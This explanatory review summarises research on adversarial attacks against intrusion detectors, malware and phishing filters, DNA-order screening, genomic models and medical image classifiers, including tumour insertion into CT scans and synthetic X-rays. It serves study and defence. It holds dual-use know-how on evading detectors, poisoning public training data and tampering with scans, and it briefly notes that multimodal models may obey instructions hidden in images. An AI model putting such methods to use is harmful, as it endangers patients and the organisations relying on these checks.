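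Security staff may react to an alert hours or days later, by which time the intruder may have tried many variations of the attack. If the staff disconnect the infected machine on Thursday, the intruder doesn't know which of Tuesday's connections gave it away, or whether the detector was involved at all. If nothing happens for a week, the intruder can't easily tell whether the traffic fooled the detector or the alert is still waiting in a queue.

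Every query also risks detection. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of causing an alert that someone investigates, independently of the others. An intruder would then have about a 90% chance of sending 10 queries unnoticed, a 37% chance of sending 100, and a 1 in 23,000 chance of sending 1,000. An attack that needs 1,000 queries may be easy against a public website, but it would be reckless against an intrusion detector. Spreading the queries out at 20 a day would take 50 days and would not remove the risk.

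Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which the intruder can get answers from the detector. The detector may automatically block suspicious traffic, so the intruder sees which connections fail. The intruder may gain access to the detector's logs or console, which the researchers consider unlikely. Or the company may use a commercial product that the intruder can buy and query in private without limit, although the intruder has to find out which product it is and imitate the company's settings and network.

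The last power, manipulation depth, is where the intruder makes the change. Most intruders can alter only the real traffic, which puts them in problem space. To edit the feature list directly, an intruder would have to control the software that computes it. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. They reviewed attacks published up to March 2021, and few assumed an attacker this weak. In a more recent review of practicality, elShehaby and Matrawy also find that these attacks remain impractical.

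### Customers, contributors and insiders in biology

A customer who orders synthetic DNA writes the entire sequence and so controls the whole input. Suppliers may screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a malicious customer might hope to get one past the screening. The customer learns whether the supplier fills the order, but can't be sure why an order was refused, since the supplier may also check the customer's identity or ask an employee to review the order. A series of suspicious orders would draw attention, as repeated probes would on a company network.

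Someone who contributes to a public sequence database may be able to poison a future genomic foundation model by submitting false or mislabelled sequences, because developers train these models on large public collections. The contributor can't be sure that a developer will use those entries, and curators may remove them. But if the developer releases the model, the contributor can download it and test whether the poisoning worked, which an intruder who tries to poison a company's private detector can't do.

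A laboratory insider who can alter a sequence file before classification can often also swap the sample or edit the report, so they may not need an adversarial change. The same objection applies to medical billing fraud. An adversarial change is useful mainly when someone else will run the classifier and the insider has to send them a sequence that looks genuine. This could happen if a journal, regulator or partner company checked the laboratory's data with its own software.

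White-box attacks are more plausible in biology than in network security because research groups often publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download a copy and compute gradients on it, as Luo and colleagues did in their benchmark. If a working system uses an adapted version of the public model, the downloaded copy is only a surrogate, and the attack has to transfer to the adapted version.

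### What investigators have found outside the laboratory

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals use the methods researchers study. The team shared only its first author with the 2021 paper and included people from security companies and Meta. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

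Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to examine. The researchers went through the phishing pages among them by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been familiar for decades, but no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

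This is useful evidence about what confuses a working detector, but it is limited evidence about gradient attacks because the researchers examined pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as it did with Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits. A phishing page that the detector confidently labeled "benign" would not have been among the 9,000. The researchers acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients after all, although nobody can yet prove it.

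Their other case studies help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many attempts. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so spammers learn little about the model from it. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the attack with the fewest queries may have taken more human time.

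Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as research on adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars and none counted the attacker's working time, though a criminal choosing between methods would care about both.

More recent work largely accepts their conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and treats simple changes made without queries or knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. But an attacker can produce adversarial examples without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file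 and keeps the ones that work best. This method needs feedback after each attempt, which someone with a copy of an antivirus program can get in private but an intruder facing a company's network detector usually can't.

### Commercial classifiers that researchers have evaded

Several of the best-documented evasions involve products whose outputs the researchers could observe. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security evaded Proofpoint's email filter after noticing that it left its scores in email headers. They used the scores to build a copy of the model, then applied what they learned from the copy to the real one. In 2021, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's malware classifiers without access to its internals. They used gradients from a surrogate model to alter malware files, most of which evaded the real classifier. MITRE lists both cases as exercises, meaning that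 no criminal carried them out.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the same period, describes a flaw in an antivirus product based on a neural network. Researchers at Skylight Cyber made simple changes to known malware, and the product then mistook about 85% of the malicious files they tested for benign ones. The figure was 50% in the manufacturer's own tests. The researchers published their findings on 18 July 2019, and the company patched the product three days later. The CERT Coordination Center judged that even unsophisticated attackers could have used the flaw, though its notice does not report that any criminals did. It expected the patched product to remain open to other manipulation.

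Two further cases are closer to intrusion detection. Both are on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS cases. In *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks evaded their own company's detector for the internet domains that networks of infected computers use to communicate. In the other case, researchers altered malware traffic and a detector labelled it benign with more than 80% confidence. The description omits how many samples they tried and whether the malware still worked, so it shows that evasion was possible but not how often it would succeed.

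*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions how much such cases reveal about real danger. Its survey draws mainly on ATLAS. One of its objections is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them. This objection is weaker for antivirus software and spam filters, because malware authors and spammers have an obvious interest in evading them.

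MITRE also lists incidents that involved real criminals. Two people in China deceived the facial recognition service of Shanghai's tax office by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million through false invoices. In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million after getting past ID.me, an identity verification service. He wore a wig in the photograph on each forged driving licence and the same wig in the matching selfie. The software correctly found that the two pictures showed the same person, so this was document fraud and not an adversarial example.

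### Medical and biological cases

None of these sources documents a confirmed criminal attack on a medical or biological classifier. The 14 ATLAS entries numbered CS0004 to CS0017 describe nine exercises and five incidents, none with a medical or biological target. The full catalogue contains 68 case studies, according to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a company that sells security training. The 2022 search of the AI Incident Database covered all fields and found no adversarial examples. The medical frauds that Finlayson and colleagues describe are hypothetical, though they are based on older, real kinds of fraud.

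The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks aren't happening in medicine and biology than in computer security. Security companies employ people to examine suspicious files and pages, and even they cannot rule out gradient attacks. A hospital that finds a wrong diagnosis has little reason to suspect manipulated pixels, because classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the image the classifier received with a saved original.

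### Whether AI agents make attacks easier

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a remark on their poster that most of the effort in an attack goes into engineering. Computing an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. AI agents that write and test code could reduce this work, especially for an attacker who has a private copy of the target to test against. This is an inference from that remark, and none of the cases above measures it.

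Better coding skills would not let an intruder see a company's alerts. An agent probing an unfamiliar network would face the same uncertainty as a person, and if it worked faster it might trigger more alerts. An agent's success at breaking into a test network is therefore little evidence that it can evade detection, unless the network has a working detector and defenders who respond to it.

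## Small perturbations of diagnostic images

An attacker can alter a diagnostic image at several points between the scanner and the classifier, and software that later processes the image may undo the change. Most published experiments alter the pixel values just before the classifier receives them, which bypasses that software.

### From the scanner to the model

A scanner records signals, such as echoes of sound or the intensity of X-rays, and software builds an image from them. An attack can interfere with this reconstruction. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) cites a 2020 attack by Byra and colleagues that modified ultrasound image reconstruction to target classifiers of fatty liver disease. A patterned patch on the camera lens, as in the ophthalmologist example, acts even earlier, by changing the light before the camera records it.

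The scanner sends the finished image to the hospital's picture archive (PACS). Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, warn that an attacker might compromise the software that processes images or change the data as it travels between systems. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash would expose changes made after capture, but not a patch on the lens.

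Before classification, software usually crops the image, resizes it and rescales its pixel values. Suppose it shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 256 pixels a side by averaging, so that each new pixel is the mean of 64 original pixels. If an attacker raises half of those 64 pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount, the change disappears. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random, about an eighth of the change typically remains. An attacker who knows about the resizing can shift all 64 pixels in the same direction, which changes the new pixel by the full amount.

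Rounding can erase a perturbation. An 8-bit file has 256 grey levels, so a pixel that moves by less than half a level returns to its old value when someone saves the image. A 12-bit file has 4,096 levels and can preserve changes about 16 times smaller. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers for three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters across an image. The researchers started with a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and retrained it on public medical images.

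Their PGD attack took 20 steps with a budget of 0.02. They don't give the pixel scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, the budget is about five of the 256 grey levels. They also tested adversarial patches, which are visible and work on any image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy. In the "surrogate" rows, the researchers computed the attack on a separately trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
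|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The ordinary patch, used as a control, came from the real image that the model assigned most confidently to the attacker's target class. It did much less damage than the adversarial patches, so those patches must do more than cover part of the picture or add signs of another diagnosis.

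Accuracy understates the control's effect on chest X-rays. A better measure here is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every healthy image scores higher than every diseased one. The ordinary patch left the X-ray classifier's accuracy at 92.1% but cut its AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539. This can happen when most images are healthy, because a model that misses nearly all the disease is still right most of the time. The white-box attacks reduced the AUROC to 0.000 on all three tasks.

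### Why medical classifiers failed at smaller budgets

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the three tasks with the same type of network and much smaller budgets. They cropped the images to 224 by 224 pixels. At a budget of 1/255, a change of at most one grey level, white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the eye and chest images and 0.43% on the skin images. FGSM was weaker and left the skin classifier with 30% accuracy.

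Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they said often need a perturbation budget above 8/255. That figure came from targeted attacks, but they counted any wrong label as a success in their own attacks. Forcing a classifier with 1,000 classes to give one chosen label is harder than making it give any of the 999 wrong ones, so the comparison overstates the difference.

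The chest X-ray classifier was also weak before the attack. It classified 94% of the images correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.61, so it could barely distinguish a collapsed lung from a healthy one. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how a good pneumothorax detector would respond. The eye and skin classifiers had better AUROCs before the attack, at 0.82 and 0.79.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the vulnerability. One is that biological textures give an attacker more pixels that strongly affect the classifier's loss. They mapped the pixels with the most effect and found that these covered a much larger area in some medical images than in photographs. They consider this only a partial explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too.

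They put more weight on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish 1,000 kinds of everyday object, and its middle layers produced much simpler patterns for medical images than for photographs. They then measured the loss while moving each image in two adversarial directions, by up to 8/255 in each. The loss rose far more steeply around medical images than around photographs. This steepness explains why a small change is enough to fool the network, but it doesn't show that the network's size is the cause. Training networks of several sizes on the same images would be a more direct test.

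*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, repeats a suggestion from Dong and colleagues that classifiers may have to separate classes of medical images by small differences, because the images are highly standardized and their foreground and background features overlap. A small perturbation can then be enough to change the predicted class.

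Adding diseases made the chest X-ray classifier easier to attack. At a perturbation limit of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two classes and 3.0% with four. Part of the drop from two classes to four reflects a harder task, since accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%.

### Detectors that caught nearly every attack

Ma and colleagues also found that the attacked images were easy to detect. For each image, they recorded the 128 outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate clean images from attacked ones using these outputs. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all four attacks on all three tasks. Another detector, which measured how close an image's internal features were to those of training images in the same class, scored above 0.99. A detector trained only on FGSM images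 recognized the other three attacks perfectly, but the researchers had made its training and test images from the same originals.

Heat maps of the regions that drove each decision suggest a reason. The network relied mainly on the lesion in clean medical images, but on areas unrelated to the diagnosis after an attack. In photographs, the attack moved the focus less, for example from a cat's ear to its face.

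These scores apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or ignore it. The attacks raised the classifier's loss but included no term for keeping its internal features normal. An adaptive attack could add the detector's score to the loss. Ma and colleagues expected that attacks concentrating on diseased regions might produce features that look more like normal ones.

### Transformers on pathology slides

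In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The main task was to identify the subtype of a kidney cancer from a stained tissue slide. They trained the models on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. They cut each slide into tiles 512 pixels wide, classified 100 of them and averaged the results.

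The table shows the AUROC under white-box PGD at three budgets. "Hardened" models had gone through adversarial training.

| Kidney cancer model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Hardened ResNet | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Hardened transformer | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

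Without hardening, the transformer resisted attacks much better than the ResNet. Its advantage is less clear among hardened models. On kidney cancer, the hardened ResNet scored slightly higher at every perturbation budget. On a second task, separating two types of stomach cancer, the hardened transformer did better at the two larger budgets, with an AUROC of 0.657 against 0.595 at the largest. The unhardened ResNet's AUROC on that task fell from 0.782 to 0.000 under attack.

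Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and more pre-training data than the ResNet. It was much easier to attack than the transformer, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, so a small change to the input had less effect on its loss. Small gradients can sometimes make attacks that depend on them fail even when a model is vulnerable, but the transformer also resisted Square, an attack that tries random changes without using gradients. At the largest budget in the table, Square changed the prediction for 24.0% of tiles with the ResNet and 3.1% with the transformer.

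The budgets were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is less than half of one grey level, too little for an ordinary 8-bit file to store. At a larger budget of 0.1, PGD changed the ResNet's prediction for 64.0% of tiles and the transformer's for 60.9%, so the transformer had lost most of its advantage.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give this larger budget little practical weight because they place it at the limit of what people can see. In their own test, however, the limit was higher, at 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer. By those thresholds, an attacker could use a budget of 0.1 unnoticed, and choosing a transformer would then offer little protection. The test was very small, with one doctor judging three tiles at 50 noise levels.

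Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a single noise pattern and added it to many different tissue images. They attacked seven pathology foundation models, which are large networks, usually transformers, that developers pre-train on up to millions of slides and then adapt to particular tasks. On tumour images from a dataset not used to compute the pattern, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points.

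Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 50 times the largest budget in the table above. The two studies don't conflict, because the transformers in the 2022 study resisted tiny changes and those in the 2026 study failed under larger ones. Wang and colleagues describe their altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but also mention "clear visual perturbations" in the tumour dataset.

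### How the choice of test changes the answer

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Each used only one dataset, nine tested only two-class models, and nine tested only one network design. The researchers then ran a broader test with three public datasets (NIH, CheXpert and PadChest), seven models and 18 diseases, and found that the models' ranking depended on how robustness was measured.

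The scoring rule changed which model was more accurate under attack. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so accuracy was measured by comparing each model's top-ranked labels with the true ones. Under white-box PGD on NIH images, with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps, the model trained on NIH images had 13.8% accuracy and the PadChest model had 8.3% when only the top label counted. When the top three labels counted, the PadChest model had 34.9% and the NIH model had 21.4%.

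A weakness of the top-three score, as the paper defines it, is that it can depend partly on how the software breaks ties. If an X-ray shows only one disease, the other 17 all have a true value of zero, but two of them still have to fill the second and third places.

Accuracy also depended on the test images. The NIH model kept 34.4% top-label accuracy on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. A DenseNet, another convolutional design, did better than a ResNet on NIH images (4.8% against 3.3%) but worse on PadChest images (8.6% against 11.4%). A hospital that chose between the two designs after testing on one dataset could pick the weaker one for its own patients' images.

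The attacker's goal also changed the result. Ghamizi and colleagues built an attack that pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. Infiltration and pneumothorax, for example, seldom appear on the same X-ray. The NIH model's top-label accuracy was 13.8% under the ordinary attack and 2.7% under this one. If the two attacks had the same budget, the ordinary one must have missed many perturbations that would have worked, because mistaking one disease for an unrelated one also counts as a success for the ordinary attack.

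Their results at different budgets are also evidence that the search was imperfect. Top-label accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, but a perfect search could never do worse with a larger budget, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The researchers suggest that 25 steps were too few to explore the larger space.

This weakens Ghamizi and colleagues' conclusion that earlier reports of 100% success against chest X-ray classifiers are far from true and that some models are resilient. Those models may have survived only because the search was incomplete, and the earlier reports concerned simpler tasks with two to four classes. They also cite Ma and colleagues as showing that vulnerability decreases with more labels, which is the opposite of what that study found. Ghamizi and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a single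 dataset, design and scoring rule can't establish which classifier is safest.

### Patterns that people can't recognize

Some classifiers may be easy to attack because they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. A feature is any pattern in the image that helps predict the label. It is robust if it still points to the right class after a small adversarial change, as the shape of a kidney usually does. Nonrobust features point to a different class after such a change, and they generally look like noise to people.

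The researchers used five small benchmark tasks from a collection called MedMNIST, including colon tissue, chest X-rays for pneumonia and scans of the retina. To find out whether nonrobust features are useful by themselves, they did the following for each task:

1. They trained a convolutional network on the ordinary images.
2. For every training image that it classified correctly, they picked a random target class and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
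3. They gave the altered image the target class as its new label. A kidney that the network now called a liver went into the new dataset as "liver", though it still looked like a kidney.
4. They trained a second network on these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Because the targets were random, the labels in the new training set were systematically related only to the patterns that PGD had added, not to the visible anatomy. The second network still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.2% on colon tissue, where guessing among nine classes would give 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The added patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary images and correlate with the true diagnosis.

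AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attack methods, used the same budget and reduced both the ordinary networks and those trained on the relabelled images to 0% balanced accuracy, except for one network that classified a single breast image correctly. For networks trained only on nonrobust features, this result nearly follows from the definition, since nonrobust features are those that a change of this size can reverse.

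The ordinary networks' failure is more informative because they could also use robust features. Suppose an organ's shape contributes +2 to the score for "kidney" and a nonrobust pattern contributes +3. If an attack leaves the shape alone but changes the pattern's contribution to −3, the total falls to −1 and the label changes. A network that uses the anatomy can therefore still fail if it gives the nonrobust pattern enough weight.

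Mouton and colleagues reduced that weight with a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the attacker adds δ, and β, here 5, is the weight on this term. Networks trained this way kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack.

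The hardened networks were less accurate on clean images. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on colon tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. They usually did better on images damaged by blur, noise or changes in contrast. For damaged retinal scans, the average rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. A hospital with consistent equipment might prefer the ordinary network, while one that receives images of varying quality might prefer the hardened one even if it doesn't expect an attack.

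Ordinary image damage can be a serious problem even without an attack. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured how often a classifier stays correct when a natural distortion is drawn at random rather than chosen as the worst case. A small ResNet correctly classified 90.7% of clean colon images, but only 66.0% when the images were out of focus and 40.2% when they had motion blur. A wrong label on a blurred image is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

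Mouton and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Ma and colleagues used about 50,000 pixels per image, while a hospital's chest X-ray often has more than four million. The tiles used by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues came closest to clinical detail, with each pixel covering half a thousandth of a millimetre of tissue. Results from tiny images could understate the vulnerability of full-size images, because more pixels give an attacker more small changes to add up, or overstate it, because shrinking a full-size image before classification can remove some of those changes. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution and in transformers, but they didn't test either.

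### Rebuilding an X-ray with an image generator

In August 2026, Pal and colleagues described an attack on chest X-ray classifiers that sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that removes noise from images, guided by a text description.

The attack compresses the original X-ray into the generator's internal format, adds noise and uses the generator to restore the image, guided by a text description. The description reads "chest X-ray image of" followed by an artificial word with no fixed meaning in place of a disease's name. The classifier then processes the restored X-ray, and the attack uses the classifier's gradient to adjust how the text part of the system interprets the description. It repeats this until the classifier errs, and keeps the misclassified image closest to the original. The attack does not change the generator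 or the classifier.

Pal and colleagues first attacked classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and reduced a DenseNet's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389 and a ResNet's from 0.756 to 0.565. In a test covering 15 diseases at once, the scores of three classifiers fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The attack made classifiers miss real findings in some X-rays and report false ones in others.

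Pal and colleagues report that their method did more damage than FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack while keeping the images closer to the originals. The comparison is doubtful because the older attacks performed so poorly. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues used PGD in 2018 to reduce a ResNet's AUROC to 0.000. The task was different, but the large gap suggests that Pal and colleagues didn't run PGD at full strength.

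Restoring an image with a generator changes it slightly even without an attack. The reported results include no X-rays restored with an ordinary description, so the restoration itself may cause some of the drop in AUROC.

Simple image cleaning did little to stop the attack. On one of the 15-disease classifiers, JPEG compression raised the AUROC under attack from 0.444 to 0.465, and smoothing to 0.458. Adversarial training with 75% altered images raised it to 0.536, still far below the classifier's 0.799 on clean X-rays. Compression helped somewhat more against PGD, raising the AUROC from 0.496 to 0.533.

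Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to assess the altered X-rays to check whether they still supported the same diagnosis. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the 15-disease test. In the remaining 26.2% of the 15-disease images, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease. If so, the true label changed too, and those images aren't adversarial examples.

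Some of the changed readings may not be due to the attack, since a clinician can interpret the same X-ray differently on two occasions. Showing the clinician some unaltered X-rays twice would have measured how often that happens. The researchers call their assessment initial and recommend repeating it with several radiologists and measuring how well they agree.

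## Altered scans and instructions hidden in medical images

Pal and colleagues wanted to fool only the classifier, so their method failed if it also changed the visible signs of disease in an X-ray. Some attackers would want to change those signs, because adding a tumour to a scan or erasing one can mislead both the doctor and the classifier. Another kind of attack leaves the anatomy unchanged and places words in the image or the accompanying text. Models that read both images and text may follow those words as instructions. Neither attack has to keep its pixel changes small.

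### Tumours added to and removed from lung scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to alter CT scans of lungs. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained two generators to fill in a missing block of a scan to match the surrounding tissue. One, trained on large nodules (round growths that can be cancerous), filled the gap with a tumour. The other, trained on tiny harmless nodules, filled it with healthy-looking lung. With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that they could intercept scans on the way to its archive.

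Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any were fake. Tumours had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, and half of those showed cancer. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged that a third of those tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. According to the paper's summary, they called 94% of the patients with removed tumours healthy, although its table of results by patient shows 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. On the genuine scans, the same radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors on the altered ones.

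A lung cancer classifier that had won a $1 million competition did about as badly. It reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose scans had tumours removed. The paper nevertheless describes the classifier as completely fooled. The attack did not use the classifier's gradients or a surrogate model.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 new scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed patients in 60% of readings with added tumours (9 of 15) and 87% of those with removed tumours (13 of 15), though these samples are small. The warning probably helped more with added tumours because a suspicious radiologist can check a visible tumour for oddities, while a removed one leaves nothing obvious to check. The warning also led the radiologists to call some real tumours fake.

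A cruder attack, pasting ready-made tumours into healthy scans, failed. One of the three radiologists examined ten such scans alongside ten with real tumours and identified every fake, but also judged three of the real tumours to be fake. The paper contrasts this with CT-GAN's near-perfect success in the first trial, but this radiologist knew to look for fakes, unlike those in that trial. The fairer comparison is with the trial in which radiologists were warned, where CT-GAN's added tumours fooled them 60% of the time.

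### Altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on real images. Of the 44 cancer images it had classified correctly, it classified 42 (95.5%) as negative after the researchers removed the cancer. Of the 319 normal images it had classified correctly, it classified 209 (65.5%) as positive after they inserted cancerous tissue. Overall, the alterations changed the classifier's diagnosis in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%).

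The difference between the two kinds of alteration may come partly from the classifier. It had found only 59.5% of the real cancers but recognized 87.6% of the normal images, so it already tended to label images "negative", which made an attack in that direction easier.

Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They studied 100 altered images beside the originals before judging a new set of 440.

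| Radiologist's experience | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after | Real images recognized before | Real images recognized after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped four of the five radiologists recognize fakes with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The figures clearly support this for only one radiologist, who had 12 years of experience and whose overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The radiologist with 13 years of experience caught more fakes but also mistook more real images for fakes, and overall accuracy fell from 58% to 57%.

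Before training, the radiologists missed between 29% and 71% of the fakes, while the classifier gave a wrong diagnosis on 69.1%. These figures measure different things, because the radiologists were not asked for a diagnosis. A radiologist who accepted a forged image as real might still have disagreed with the classifier about whether it showed cancer. The radiologists also judged single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's earlier mammograms.

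### Fakes from general-purpose image generators

Mirsky's and Zhou's teams had to train their own networks on medical images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, instead used two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They requested X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, using descriptions from real radiology reports. Half of the requests also included a real, normal X-ray as a starting point.

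Four radiologists detected 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. They mistook 7.6% of the genuine images for fakes. The 34.0% rate is more relevant to an attack on a particular patient, because the attacker would normally start from that patient's own scan. A convincing fake might still not match the patient's earlier X-rays, which the radiologists in this study did not have.

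These readers knew that their task was to spot fakes. Tordjman and colleagues first tested radiologists who did not know. Iversen's (2026) *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* describes the study, which involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that only 41% of the radiologists suspected any fakes before the researchers mentioned them. Once they knew, they classified about 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

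Tordjman and colleagues also asked the radiologists for diagnoses, which Zhou's team had not done. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both real and synthetic images, so they identified the intended disease in the fakes about as accurately as they diagnosed real X-rays. Radiologists with more years of experience were no better at detecting fakes.

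Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* reports a blinded test of synthetic MRI images of pituitary tumours, made to help predict how firm a tumour was. Two neuroradiologists flagged 19.3% of the synthetic images as synthetic, but they also flagged 16.7% of the real ones, so they did hardly better than guessing.

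### Whose label stays the same

An altered scan counts as an adversarial example only if its true label stays the same, which depends on what the label describes. If "cancer" means that the image shows a tumour, adding a tumour changes the label, and the classifier is right to report it. The label stays the same if "cancer" means that the patient has the disease, because altering the scan does not change the patient's health. The second meaning fits hospital use better, since a hospital runs the classifier to learn about the patient, and under that meaning CT-GAN's scans are adversarial examples.

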